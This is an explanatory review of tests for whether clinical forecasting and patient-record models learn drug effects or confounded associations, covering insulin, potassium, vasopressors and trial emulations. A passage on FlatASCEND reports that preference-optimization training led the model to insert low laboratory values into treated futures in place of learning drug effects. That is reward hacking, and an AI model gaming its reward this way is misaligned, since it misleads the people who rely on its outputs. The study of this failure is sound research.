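The weak forecaster passes the sign and order tests but recommends too much insulin, as the weak network did in the previous section. The forecaster whose predictions don't depend on insulin has a smaller effect error than the reversed one. The benchmark itself averages the risk over all 48 five-minute readings in the four hours.

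### Basal insulin

The seven models cover a wide range of methods. ARIMAX, the classical statistical forecaster from the first section, predicts the next reading from recent glucose and insulin. DLinear is a linear model that forecasts glucose from past glucose alone, so insulin cannot affect its output. The GRU is a recurrent network, iTransformer and AttenGluco use attention, and PatchMLP is a simpler feed-forward network. The seventh model is PatchMLP trained with Glimmer, a loss function designed for glucose.

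The table shows how the models performed two hours after a change in basal insulin. The first column gives the ordinary accuracy of the same kinds of model, trained separately on data from real people in a clinical trial of Control-IQ.

| Model | Forecast error at 60 minutes, real patients (mg/dL) | Effect error at 120 minutes, simulator (mg/dL) | Sign agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
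| ARIMAX | 24.4 | 106.7 | 0.0% | −1.00 |
| DLinear | 23.1 | 13.8 | undefined | undefined |
| GRU | 22.3 | 55.3 | 3.1% | −0.95 |
| iTransformer | 23.4 | 61.4 | 2.3% | −0.89 |
| PatchMLP | 23.5 | 58.7 | 0.5% | −0.96 |
| AttenGluco | 22.0 | 56.4 | 4.8% | −0.87 |
| PatchMLP with Glimmer loss | 22.8 | 58.9 | 0.6% | −0.95 |

In at least 95% of cases, every model that could respond to insulin predicted that more basal insulin raises glucose. ARIMAX made this error in all 640 cases.

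The GRU and ARIMAX also greatly exaggerated the effect. DLinear always predicts no effect, so its effect error of 13.8 mg/dL is the typical size of the true effects. For the GRU to have an error of 55 mg/dL, its predicted effects must typically have been at least 41 mg/dL, about three times the true size and in the wrong direction. By the same reasoning, ARIMAX's predicted effects were typically at least 93 mg/dL.

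Readers could not detect this from the ordinary accuracy figures. Namazi and Shakeri trained models on data from four clinical trials with 643 participants aged 2 to 79. For forecasts 60 minutes ahead, the best network in each trial had an error of 22 to 31 mg/dL, compared with 28 to 38 for repeating the last reading. At most about 3% of the trained models' forecasts fell into the clinically inaccurate zones of a standard error chart. DLinear's error was only 1 mg/dL higher than the best network's in the trial shown in the table.

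An earlier version of the paper reported a milder result for ARIMAX, with a rank correlation of −0.17 and an effect error of 9.8 mg/dL at 120 minutes, so that model's result depends on how researchers specify it and set up the test. The networks in the earlier version had rank correlations between −0.90 and −1.00 for basal insulin, so their reversal appears in both versions.

### Boluses

The models did better with boluses, but only towards the end of the four hours. The table gives sign agreement at four times after the added bolus, with the typical size of the true effect in the last row.

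| Model | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 240 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 14.5% | 11.6% | 13.3% | 85.7% |
| GRU | 12.2% | 17.2% | 33.7% | 76.2% |
| iTransformer | 7.4% | 8.1% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| PatchMLP | 7.6% | 10.0% | 45.6% | 76.4% |
| AttenGluco | 26.3% | 25.3% | 33.1% | 61.7% |
| PatchMLP with Glimmer loss | 7.7% | 10.3% | 42.5% | 73.4% |
| *True effect (mg/dL)* | *1* | *9* | *27* | *37* |

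One of the thirteen plans adds no insulin, so its true and predicted effects should both be zero. This gives a model about 8 percentage points even if it has learned nothing about insulin's effect. The models with the lowest figures in the table therefore got practically every nonzero dose wrong.

ARIMAX scored 86% at four hours, the best result in the benchmark, with a rank correlation of +0.67. At two hours, its rank correlation for the same boluses was −0.81. Reporting only one of these times would make the model look either sound or badly reversed.

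The networks' results for boluses also changed more between versions of the paper than those for basal insulin. The bolus rank correlations at 120 minutes were between −0.91 and −1.00 in the earlier version and range from −0.08 to −0.54 in the revision.

### Choosing a dose

When the models chose doses, each menu also included the original plan, for a total of nine basal and fourteen bolus options. The table compares the models' choices with two simple policies: keeping Control-IQ's plan and always taking the largest dose on the menu. The researchers found the second policy by looking at the test results, so its score overstates how good it is.

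| Policy | Basal: match rate | Basal: regret | Bolus: match rate | Bolus: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the largest dose | 47.5% | 0.8 | 47.5% | 1.2 |
| Control-IQ's plan | 7.5% | 3.0 | 3.8% | 3.9 |
| ARIMAX | 3.8% | 4.9 | 6.3% | 3.8 |
| DLinear | 7.5% | 5.0 | 6.3% | 3.9 |
| GRU | 6.3% | 4.7 | 8.8% | 3.1 |
| iTransformer | 7.5% | 4.6 | 11.3% | 3.7 |
| PatchMLP | 11.3% | 4.7 | 30.0% | 1.9 |
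| AttenGluco | 7.5% | 4.5 | 13.8% | 2.0 |
| PatchMLP with Glimmer loss | 5.0% | 4.7 | 31.3% | 1.7 |

For basal insulin, following any model's recommendations was worse than leaving the plan unchanged. The largest dose was best in 38 of the 80 episodes, and in 36 of those 38 ARIMAX recommended stopping basal insulin, as expected of a model that has learned the causal direction in reverse.

For boluses, ARIMAX had the best sign agreement and ranking at four hours but almost the worst regret. Judging by the bolus table, this is probably because the risk score covers all four hours and ARIMAX had the sign wrong for at least the first two. It therefore predicted that an extra dose would be harmful on average, and selected no extra dose in 67 of the 80 episodes.

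A large dose often scores best in this benchmark partly because the episode ends after four hours, so the score omits any low glucose that the remaining insulin causes later. The simulator's best choice also depends on knowledge of upcoming meals, which no real pump has. Namazi and Shakeri warn against reading the results as dosing advice or as evidence that Control-IQ gives too little insulin. When they removed every option above a factor of two, the models still chose badly, with regret for basal insulin of 3.0 or more for every model, compared with 1.5 for leaving the plan alone.

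### Why the order comes out almost perfectly backwards

Because the plans differ only in the amount of insulin, a rank correlation near −1 adds little to the finding that the sign is wrong. If the true glucose falls steadily with the amount and the forecast rises steadily with it, every pair of plans comes out in the wrong order. The score does rule out a haphazard response to insulin, which would have scored around zero. These models had learned a strong and consistent response in the wrong direction.

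Namazi and Shakeri attribute this to confounding, since Control-IQ gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising. They also compare slopes. In the ordinary simulated records, each extra unit of basal insulin went with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher, while in the controlled runs it lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. For boluses, the slopes were +7.5 and −3.3. The misleading slope is almost six times as steep as the true one for basal insulin and about twice as steep for boluses, which fits the worse results for basal insulin. Namazi and Shakeri add that these associations do not establish a unique cause.

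The raw slopes leave something unexplained, because the models also saw past glucose and could account for doses that had reacted to it.

One possible reason for the remaining reversal is that the networks' input included the insulin plan for the whole forecast period, during both training and testing. In training, that plan was the insulin Control-IQ went on to deliver, so it contained information about later glucose readings, as the 1 pm dose did in the earlier example of a noon forecast. The networks would therefore associate a quadrupled basal rate lasting four hours with glucose that had stayed high throughout.

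The results at 30 minutes support this explanation. Insulin acts slowly, so by then the changed basal plans had typically moved true glucose by only 0.06 mg/dL. If a model treated planned insulin purely as a cause, its forecast would barely have changed. The networks' forecasts changed enough to produce effect errors between 15 and 26 mg/dL.

But the planned input can't be the whole cause, because ARIMAX reversed the effect too. It works one five-minute step at a time. Each prediction uses the two previous glucose values and the last four hours of insulin, and the predicted value then feeds into the next step. ARIMAX therefore never sees insulin from later in the forecast period. Two other gaps could explain its error:

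- The simulator models received no information about meals, so they may attribute to boluses the rise that food causes.
- Each prediction uses the insulin recorded at the same five-minute mark as the reading being predicted. If the pump set that dose after taking the reading, the dose had already reacted to the outcome.

Even a small bias of this kind would accumulate, because up to 98.7% of a deviation in the fitted model carries over from one step to the next. If a changed basal rate added the same error at each of the 48 steps, the total error after four hours would be about 36 times that of a single step. An added bolus enters only once, which may be another reason the models handled boluses better.

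The missing meals might also explain why the sign for boluses improves with time. After a meal with insulin, glucose typically rises and then falls. A model that has learned this pattern would forecast a rise soon after a bolus and lower glucose some hours later, so it would have the right sign at four hours even if it had learned little about insulin's effect.

Retraining the networks could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could add meals to the inputs, or have the networks forecast one step at a time from insulin delivered before each reading. They could also randomly vary the insulin in the simulated training data. If the reversal disappeared with random variation but persisted after the other changes, the remaining cause would be confounding not captured by the inputs. The published comparison includes none of these experiments.

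### Two more encouraging tests

In *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated a known drug effect with EHRFlow, a model that forecasts how a patient's condition changes between visits, and the estimate was close to the true value. They used Synthea, a program that generates artificial patient records, to simulate the same population twice from the same random starting point. In one run, they blocked all prescriptions of drugs for high blood pressure. In the simulator, the drugs lowered systolic pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, by 20.48 mmHg.

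They trained EHRFlow on both runs with a label for treatment, then generated forecasts with and without the drugs. The training data included both versions of each patient in one design and only one version of each in another. Across two variants of the model, the estimated effect ranged from −18.4 to −20.4 mmHg. The average errors were 0.07 to 2.07 mmHg, but results varied by about 2 mmHg between training runs, so the smallest error is partly due to chance.

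EHRFlow's task was much easier than that of the glucose models. The researchers decided who was treated, so treatment did not indicate how ill a patient was. The raw difference between the treated and untreated groups was already about −23 mmHg. The data showed this difference correctly, so a model only had to reproduce it, whereas the glucose models had to avoid reproducing a reversed one. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, not evidence that the model can estimate treatment effects from observational data.

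Yu and Ha (2026), in *From Explanations to Interventions*, used a simulator to test changes derived from a predictor. Their method searches for small edits to past events that would switch a trained predictor's output to an outcome the user chose in advance. It follows the predictor's reasoning steps to find promising edits. In a case study with Pulse, a simulator of human physiology, the chosen outcome was survival, and the method returned six changes in treatment. Yu and Ha ran each change in a new simulation, and the patient survived in five of the six.

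Five successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate from about 36% to over 99%. The check also covers only treatments that the predictor predicted would help. If a predictor had reversed the effect of a helpful drug, it would not recommend that drug, and the error could go unnoticed. The paired glucose test avoids this problem by running every candidate plan, including those a model predicts would do poorly.

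### What the simulator leaves out

A simulator is itself a model, so these tests measure how well a forecasting model agrees with the simulator's equations. This matters little for the direction of insulin's effect, which is well established. It matters more for the size of the effect and the best dose, which depend on how the equations describe absorption and how much the virtual people differ. Pulse is also built on equations, and researchers have tested them against patient records.

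Confounding is also simpler in the simulator than in a clinic. One program made all the dosing decisions except the mealtime boluses, and the signals it used are known. In hospital records, many people choose treatments for reasons that nobody writes down, so a model that passed the paired test could still fail there.

A failure in the simulator does not necessarily carry over to models trained on real patients either. The forecasters that reversed the effect of basal insulin were trained on simulated records, and separate models were trained on the four clinical trials. People forget doses, guess at carbohydrates and change their habits, so their doses may vary more than a pump's for reasons unrelated to glucose. Models trained on their records might therefore show a weaker reversal, but the paired test cannot measure it because the test subtracts one run from another, and real patients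 have only one.

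## How can drugs with known effects expose a reversed model?

Researchers can test a model without a simulator because they know which way many drugs move a measurement. For example, insulin lowers both glucose and potassium, and steroids raise glucose. Researchers can write an order for such a drug into a real patient's record, let the model continue the record, and check whether the forecast moves in the known direction.

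Some groups already use models of this kind to plan care. Pickard, Qi and Li (2026), in *EHR-MPC*, trained one on sepsis patients' records from eight hospitals and had a program choose treatments by simulating their results. They call it a *digital twin*, a model of one real patient meant to show what would happen under different treatments. They evaluated the choices by reweighting past records and running further simulations, without treating any patients. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) leaves treatment choices out of its simulations and notes that there is no widely accepted way to evaluate them yet.

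### From one record to two sets of futures

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe the procedure in detail. TWICE is a sequence model of intensive care records. It continues a patient's record one entry at a time, and each sampled continuation is one possible future. For patients with dangerously high potassium, the test of insulin has five steps:

1. The researchers find the first potassium reading of at least 6.0 mmol/L in a patient who has had no potassium-lowering drug for 24 hours, and cut the record there. They found 221 such points.
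2. In the control arm, the model samples 50 futures that contain none of the drugs under comparison. Whenever it draws an order for one of them, the program discards the order and draws again.
3. In the insulin arm, the program writes in an insulin order 63 minutes after the reading, which is the median delay in the training records. Both arms use the same random seeds, so their futures are identical up to that moment. After the order, the model may continue with any treatment.
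4. In each arm, the researchers take the futures with a potassium reading in the first four hours and count how often the first such reading is below 5.5 mmol/L.
5. The predicted effect is the share in the insulin arm minus the share in the control arm, averaged over all the patients.

This is g-computation for the plan "order insulin now, then continue with usual care", so it gives a treatment effect only under g-computation's assumptions. Without the ban on rival orders, many control futures would also contain insulin, and the difference between the arms would shrink.

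Lyu and colleagues chose the outcomes and expected directions in advance. An effect passes if its whole 95% confidence interval lies on the expected side of zero. It counts as reversed if the interval lies on the other side, and as inconclusive if the interval includes zero.

### What each check can catch

The *target* of a treatment is the measurement that it is supposed to correct. For high potassium, Lyu and colleagues combine four checks:

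- **A known effect on the target.** Insulin moves potassium from the blood into cells, so it should make a lower reading more likely. A model that ignores insulin or has reversed its effect on potassium will fail.
- **A known side effect.** Insulin can push glucose too low. This is a *positive control*, a case where the researchers know that an effect exists, and it shows whether the model has learned anything specific about the drug.
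- **An inert drug.** Pantoprazole reduces stomach acid and should not change potassium within hours. It is a *negative control*, a case where the true effect is zero. If the potassium forecast shifts anyway, the model is responding to the mere presence of an order.
- **An opposite treatment.** Potassium chloride adds potassium, so it should make a lower reading less likely. A model fails if it forecasts recovery after any order that tends to follow a high reading.

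A model can pass some of these checks for the wrong reason. The table shows what four imaginary models would do.

| What the model forecasts | Insulin lowers potassium | Insulin can cause low glucose | Pantoprazole changes nothing | Potassium chloride raises potassium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each drug's real effects | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same future whatever the order | fail | fail | pass | fail |
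| A sicker patient after any order | fail | may pass | fail | pass |
| Normal potassium after any potassium-related order | pass | fail | pass | fail |

Each of the three faulty models passes at least one check, so a researcher who ran only that check would miss the fault.

The choice of inert drug also matters. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a negative control drug must not affect the outcome and must share the sources of bias of the drug under study. Pantoprazole meets the first condition. It only partly meets the second, because doctors give it to very ill patients at risk of stress ulcers but not in response to a potassium reading. It can therefore expose a model that predicts illness after every drug order, but it may miss a bias specific to drugs for high potassium.

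Calcium is a better match. Doctors give it intravenously to protect the heart when potassium is high, but it does not lower potassium. Lyu and colleagues included it as a second inert drug.

### Why side effects are easier to learn

Confounding by indication mainly distorts estimates of a drug's intended effect. Vandenbroucke (2008), in *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*, explains that doctors usually cannot take an unexpected side effect into account when deciding whether to treat. If a patient who has never taken a penicillin gets a rash from ampicillin, for example, the doctor could not have foreseen it. Vandenbroucke concludes that ordinary records can be as valid as randomized trials for studying such effects.

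The earlier example of a drug given for a hidden need shows the difference in numbers. There, the best slope on the dose was +0.6 although the true effect was −1. Now suppose the drug also lowers a second measurement, S, by 1 per unit, and that the need has no influence on S:

S = −U + noise

The slope of the side effect S on the dose U is exactly −1, which is the true effect. For the same patients and doses, the slope for the target has the wrong sign.

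The argument is weaker for side effects that doctors know about. Dexmedetomidine, a sedative, slows the heart, so doctors may avoid it in patients whose heart rate is already low. But this caution would make the side effect look smaller than it is, so it could not explain why a model predicts a lower heart rate after the drug.

### Ten comparisons with FlatASCEND

In *FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) tested a 14.5-million-parameter model they had trained on MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of hospital records. For most comparisons, they took 500 patients who had received a given drug and cut each record just before the drug first appeared. The model then generated 200 futures per patient with the drug and 200 with a comparison entry in its place.

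FlatASCEND sorts each laboratory value into one of five equally common bands. An effect of +0.1 on glucose means glucose averaged a tenth of a band higher with the drug. For deaths, the table gives the change in percentage points.

| Comparison | Predicted effect | Verdict of Sainsbury and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin on INR (how slowly blood clots) | +0.052 | correct |
| Steroids on glucose | +0.119 | correct |
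| Furosemide instead of spironolactone on potassium | −0.061 | correct |
| Diuretics on potassium | −0.040 | correct |
| Vasopressors on deaths | +6.9 points | correct as a "treatment-context" association |
| Statins on deaths in sepsis | −0.4 points | correct as a "treatment-context" association |
| Insulin on glucose | +0.104 | wrong |
| Anticoagulants as a class on INR | −0.011 | wrong |
| Steroids on deaths in sepsis | +1.4 points | wrong |
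| Statins on glucose | +0.012 | wrong, because they expected zero |

The model predicted that insulin raises glucose almost as much as steroids, which do raise it. The insulin result was also wrong in a version that Sainsbury and colleagues trained on Stanford outpatient records.

The first four results are better evidence that the model has learned what drugs do. Three of them concern side effects, which fits Vandenbroucke's argument. The exception is warfarin, which doctors give to raise the INR. But they start it because a patient is at risk of blood clots, not because the INR is low, so this intended effect is probably less confounded than insulin's effect on glucose.

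Nine of the ten effects were statistically significant, including the reversed effect of insulin. Significance here means only that the model responds consistently across patients. Treating every simulated future as a separate patient can also overstate it. Pooling 200 futures from each of 200 patients gave warfarin's effect a p-value below 0.0001. When each patient counted once, the p-value was 0.717, and it fell to 0.0002 with 1,500 patients.

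Sainsbury and colleagues also subtracted each patient's earlier laboratory values, in order to deal with differences that existed before treatment. But both sets of futures start from the same record, so the earlier value cancels:

(value with drug − earlier value) − (value without drug − earlier value) = value with drug − value without drug

The subtraction therefore cannot remove a bias that the model has already learned.

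Realistic output did not indicate causal validity either. A simple model, which picks each entry using only the previous one, matched or beat FlatASCEND on most measures of how closely generated records resemble real ones.

### Correct answers that are no evidence

Vasopressors raise dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors give them to patients who are already at high risk of death. Sainsbury and colleagues counted the predicted rise in deaths as correct because it matches this pattern in the records, though they state that it is not an effect of the drug. By that standard, the prediction that insulin raises glucose would also be correct. A model that had learned nothing about vasopressors except who receives them would also predict the rise in deaths.

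The result for statins and deaths is also uninformative. The randomized trial SAILS had found that a statin did not reduce deaths in sepsis, and Sainsbury and colleagues judged a predicted reduction of 0.4 points to be close enough. But a model that ignored statins would have matched the trial even better. Sainsbury and colleagues were also inconsistent about small effects, since they counted a small but significant effect of statins on glucose as a failure.

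That failure is doubtful, because statins affect glucose slightly. *Effects of statin therapy on diagnoses of new-onset diabetes and worsening glycaemia* (Reith, Preiss and colleagues, 2024) combined 19 randomized, placebo-controlled trials of statins, with 123,940 participants in total. Among participants without diabetes, statins raised average glucose by 0.04 mmol/L, or about 0.7 mg/dL. Low or moderate doses also increased new diagnoses of diabetes by about 10%.

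FlatASCEND's predicted effect therefore had the right sign. It may still come from confounding, for example because many people on statins have other metabolic problems. The trials also followed people for years, while the model simulated days or weeks. But statins' effect on glucose can't serve as a negative control, because a negative control must have a true effect of zero. Bots and colleagues recommend checking that randomized trials have looked for an effect and failed to find one, and the statin trials did find one.

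### Shuffled histories and a failed reward

Sainsbury and colleagues then tested whether the predicted effects depend on the patient's history. For 200 patients, they shuffled all but the first two entries of the history before adding the drug.

| Comparison | Effect with the real order | Effect with shuffled history |
|---|---|---|
| Steroids on glucose | +0.155 | +0.077 |
| Diuretics on potassium | −0.048 | −0.022 |
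| Insulin on glucose | +0.047 | +0.054 |

Shuffling halved the two correct effects and left the reversed one about the same. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that the model uses a patient's condition to predict real drug effects, whereas its error about insulin comes from a general association between insulin and high glucose.

Three comparisons are too few to establish such a rule. With the real order, insulin's effect was less than half of its value in the main test (+0.104), a much bigger change than shuffling caused. Confounded associations may also depend on the history. For example, a model might predict more deaths after a vasopressor mainly in patients whose records already look grave, and shuffling would weaken that association too.

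They tried to correct the model's drug effects with further training, but this made the effects worse. They used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more probable, with a reward based on laboratory values in the generated futures. They ran it on an earlier model, trained on a registry of 61,000 people with diabetes, that had the right direction in all three of its comparisons between diabetes drugs, though the effects were weak (odds ratios between 0.92 and 0.98, where 1 means no difference).

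After the extra training, all three directions were wrong. The odds ratio for GLP-1 drugs compared with sulfonylureas, another class of diabetes drugs, went from 0.98 to 2.03. According to Sainsbury and colleagues, the model had learned to insert low laboratory values directly into the treated futures instead of learning how the drugs work. They attribute this to the reward and the test both measuring laboratory values. Their explanation is incomplete, because that overlap could explain how a model scored well without learning how the drugs work, but this model's test score got worse.

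### TWICE forecasts well and still fails on the target

Lyu and colleagues trained TWICE, a model with 79 million parameters, on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They first tested its forecasts of 19 events it had not been specifically trained to predict, such as low blood pressure or the start of ventilation. The forecasts came from counting events in 50 simulated futures. TWICE's average AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the event above one who does not, was 0.836. The best of 144 configurations of models trained specifically for these events scored 0.834.

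It also passed all four of its tests on side effects:

| Drug | Side effect | Predicted increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | glucose below 70 mg/dL within 6 hours | 3.1 |
| Dexmedetomidine | heart rate below 50 within 6 hours | 3.3 |
| Propofol | low blood pressure within 2 hours | 2.2 |
| Dexamethasone, a steroid | glucose above 180 mg/dL within 24 hours | 10.9 |

Comparing drugs within the same situation makes some of these results more convincing than others. When potassium was high, the other drugs tested raised the risk of low glucose by at most 0.6 points, so that effect was specific to insulin. Dexmedetomidine slowed the heart about twice as often as two other sedatives did. But those sedatives and propofol all lowered blood pressure to a similar extent, so the propofol result may partly reflect what usually happens to patients when ventilation starts.

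The model does not forecast a sicker patient after every drug order. Pantoprazole had almost no effect on its forecasts. It did not significantly change any of the main predicted outcomes for patients with high potassium, low glucose or low blood pressure, and the three significant shifts elsewhere were at most 0.6 points. Calcium changed the predicted chance of a lower potassium reading by 0.7 points, with an interval from −0.1 to +1.6.

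Lyu and colleagues exposed the problem by testing the opposite treatments in four situations. The opposite treatment did not make the target worse in any of them.

| Problem | Standard treatment | Forecast for the target | Opposite treatment | Forecast for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | insulin | better (+1.8 points) | potassium chloride | better (+1.3 points) |
| Low glucose | dextrose (sugar) | better | insulin | better, by about as much |
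| Low oxygen on a ventilator | more oxygen | better | less oxygen | better, by about as much |
| Low blood pressure | norepinephrine | worse (−1.4 points) | nicardipine | not worse |

Norepinephrine is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, but the model learns the opposite effect. Doctors start it when blood pressure is low and not recovering, so the model learns to associate the order with pressure that is likely to stay low.

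The model forecasts almost the same improvement when the patient gets more potassium as when the patient gets insulin, so a test of insulin's effect on potassium alone would have suggested that the model had learned that effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the potassium result comes from damaged blood samples. Red blood cells can burst in the tube and release potassium, which makes the reading falsely high. A doctor who recognizes this may order potassium chloride because the patient's real level is low. In the records, the order then predicts a lower next reading, even though the drug raises potassium.

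The control arm's ban on drugs probably contributed little to the result. Because of the ban, the model could add insulin after the potassium chloride order but not in the control futures. However, it could also add insulin after pantoprazole, which did not change the main potassium outcome.

The potassium effects are uncertain. The intervals for insulin (0.9 to 2.8 points), potassium chloride (0.6 to 2.2) and calcium all overlap. Lyu and colleagues had originally chosen a reading below 6.0 within two hours as the main outcome. On that outcome, insulin's effect was 1.1 points and only just significant, while potassium chloride's was 0.7 points and inconclusive. TWICE also stores values in ten bands, and the top potassium band starts somewhere between 4.8 and 5.7 mmol/L, depending on the laboratory code. A fall from 7.0 to 6.1 stays within that band, so the test can miss part of a real effect.

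Lyu and colleagues also checked the model's forecasts for patients who had received one of the treatments. If the model had learned the treatments' effects, writing in the treatment each patient received should have improved its forecasts. It did not clearly improve them for any of 26 pairs of treatment and outcome. In the four situations with an opposite treatment, writing in the real treatment never gave better forecasts than writing in the opposite one. This check has limited power, though, because a single order moved most forecasts by only a few percentage points.

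### The same error in a simpler model

To find out whether the generative model was the source of the error, Lyu and colleagues trained gradient-boosted models, which add up many small decision trees, on the same situations. These models predict the outcome from the treatment and a summary of the last 24 hours. The researchers compared the models' predictions with the treatment switched on and off, and both of the effects tested were reversed. The models predicted that norepinephrine reduces the chance of blood pressure recovery by 14.7 percentage points and that insulin reduces the chance of a lower potassium reading by 11.0 points.

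Since two different kinds of model went wrong, Lyu and colleagues suspect that the records lack the information needed to separate the drugs' effects from the reasons for giving them. TWICE's error for norepinephrine was about a tenth as large. TWICE may have adjusted better for the patient's history, or it may just respond weakly to any single order.

Weighting patients by the probability of their treatment, as in the zidovudine study, did not help either. Both giving and withholding insulin were plausible in only 113 stays. In those stays, the estimated effect of insulin on the chance of a lower potassium reading was −22.7 points, with an interval from −47.1 to +2.0.

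### When an order changes what gets measured

An outcome based on a laboratory value counts only the futures in which someone measures that value. An order can appear to change the patient's condition by changing which futures include a measurement.

For low glucose, TWICE's simulated staff measured glucose again within an hour in 35% of control futures, 41% of futures with insulin and 48% of those with dextrose. In a made-up example, suppose glucose recovers in half of the futures in every arm. Without an order, staff mostly check patients who still look unwell, so only 15 of the 35 readings per 100 futures show recovery (43%). After dextrose, they check everyone more routinely, so 24 of 48 readings show it (50%). Dextrose then seems to improve recovery by 7 percentage points, although the true recovery rate is the same in both arms.

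This may explain part of the apparent benefit of insulin for low glucose. It cannot explain why less oxygen seemed to help patients on a ventilator, because 98% of futures in every arm included an oxygen reading. More frequent checks could also inflate the measured rate of a side effect such as "any glucose below 70", since each extra reading is another chance to find a low value.

The same problem has misled researchers who study real records. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily glucose rhythm in critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that the rhythm arose at least partly because staff measured sicker patients more often.

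### When no effect means no response

A model that ignores every order will pass every test in which the right answer is "no effect". Bots and colleagues list other reasons a negative control may show no effect despite bias. The test may be too small, two biases may cancel, or the control may not share the bias of the treatment under study. *Negative controls*, a paper on their pitfalls, adds that a control can fail for reasons unrelated to the confounding it was meant to detect, such as measurement error.

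The trial emulations in TWICE show how easily a lack of response can pass for agreement. Lyu and colleagues selected patients who met the entry criteria of two randomized trials and wrote the trial drug into their records:

- **ROSE** tested a drug that temporarily paralyzes the muscles, in patients with severe lung injury. It did not change deaths within 90 days. In 36 matching cases, TWICE predicted that the drug would raise deaths in the hospital by 1.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +5.1. That is consistent with the trial.
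- **RECOVERY** tested dexamethasone in patients with COVID-19. Among those on a ventilator, it reduced the death rate within 28 days to 0.64 times the rate without it (0.51 to 0.81). In 32 matching cases, TWICE predicted a ratio of 0.95 (0.88 to 1.04), so it missed most of the benefit.

TWICE predicted a risk of death of about 36% without dexamethasone. At that risk, the trial's ratio would mean roughly 13 fewer deaths per 100 patients, while the model's ratio means about 2. No drug in either emulation, including pantoprazole, changed the predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues therefore say they cannot tell whether the model agrees with ROSE only because it is insensitive to the drugs.

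The ROSE result also depended on how long the simulations ran. The program stops each simulated future after a fixed number of tokens (the units in which the model writes a record) and excludes futures with no outcome by then, so short limits give too much weight to patients who die or leave soon. With limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the drug appeared to raise deaths by 14.3 and 8.2 points, respectively. The excess disappeared at 32,768 tokens, the main limit Lyu and colleagues had chosen in advance.

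The emulations differ from the trials in other ways. In ROSE, 17% of patients in the comparison group received a muscle-paralyzing drug anyway, whereas the control futures contained none. TWICE's input did not include COVID-19 test results, so the researchers identified the RECOVERY patients from discharge diagnoses. The model also predicted a 54% risk of death for its untreated ROSE patients, whereas the actual death rate was 31%.

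A null result is more informative if the same model responds to a different drug that is known to change the same outcome. TWICE's forecasts of low glucose responded strongly enough to insulin that the lack of a response to other drugs is meaningful. No drug moved its forecasts of death in the same way, so null results for death are less informative. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) uses a related check for programs that predict trial results, training a second copy on the same trials with the drug's identity removed. If the copy predicts equally well, the drug's identity cannot explain the original's accuracy.

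## How do model predictions compare with randomized trials?

Checks with familiar drugs mainly test directions of effect that doctors already know. A randomized trial can also test the size of an effect, and it works for treatments whose effect nobody knew in advance. Because a trial assigns treatment at random, how ill a patient looks can't influence who gets it, and the groups differ at the start only by chance. In the notation of the first section, P(Y | X = x) then equals P(Y | do(X = x)), and researchers don't need to measure or even know about the confounders. Small groups can still differ by luck, and participants may drop out or stop taking the drug. But a trial studies real patients rather than simulated ones, and researchers know why each patient got their treatment, which hospital records don't show.

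### Two good predictions and a wrong difference

A trial's result is the difference in outcomes between its groups, or *arms*. A model can predict the outcomes in both arms well and still get the difference wrong. The figures in this invented example are the percentages of patients who recover.

| Disease | Placebo arm, real | Placebo arm, predicted | Drug arm, real | Drug arm, predicted | Real effect | Predicted effect |
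|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 27 | 30 | 23 | +10 | −4 |
| B | 10 | 17 | 20 | 13 | +10 | −4 |
| C | 70 | 77 | 80 | 73 | +10 | −4 |

This model's squared error is 93% lower than that of predicting the overall average for every arm, because the model has learned that most people recover from disease C and few from disease B. But it predicts the wrong direction of effect for all three drugs, which readers could not tell from its accuracy on the six arms.

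### HealthFormer and 41 published results

*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) compares a sequence model, HealthFormer, with 41 published results. The data come from 15,319 participants in the Human Phenotype Project, a long-term health study with visits about two years apart, and the model was trained on 12,102 of them. The data are observational and cover 667 kinds of measurement, from blood tests to sleep and diet. Only about 62,000 of the 64 million entries are for drugs.

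To simulate a trial, the researchers followed four steps:

1. They generated 200 artificial patients whose age, weight and laboratory values matched the averages and spreads that the trial had published for its participants.
2. For the control arm, HealthFormer predicted the outcome, such as LDL cholesterol, from these starting values.
3. For the treatment arm, they added entries for the drug to the same patients' records, spaced to represent regular use, and asked for the prediction again.
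4. They took the difference between the two average predictions as a percentage of the control average.

The direction counted as correct if the predicted effect had the same sign as the published one, and the size counted as correct if the predicted average fell within the published 95% confidence interval. HealthFormer got the direction right in all 41 comparisons and the size right in 30 (73%). The table shows six reductions, two where HealthFormer got the size right and four where it got the size wrong.

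| Treatment and outcome | Published | HealthFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, systolic blood pressure | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 46% | 24.7% |
| High-dose semaglutide, body weight | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| Ramipril, systolic blood pressure | 2.4% | 10.1% |
| Empagliflozin, systolic blood pressure | 3.1% | 9.8% |

Lutsker and colleagues attribute the underestimates mainly to the training data, in which few people had such large changes and statin entries do not record the drug's strength. For newer diabetes drugs such as empagliflozin, the model overestimated the additional effects on blood pressure and weight. They suggest that other changes happening at the same time make these drugs look more effective in observational data, a form of confounding that exaggerates a benefit instead of reversing it.

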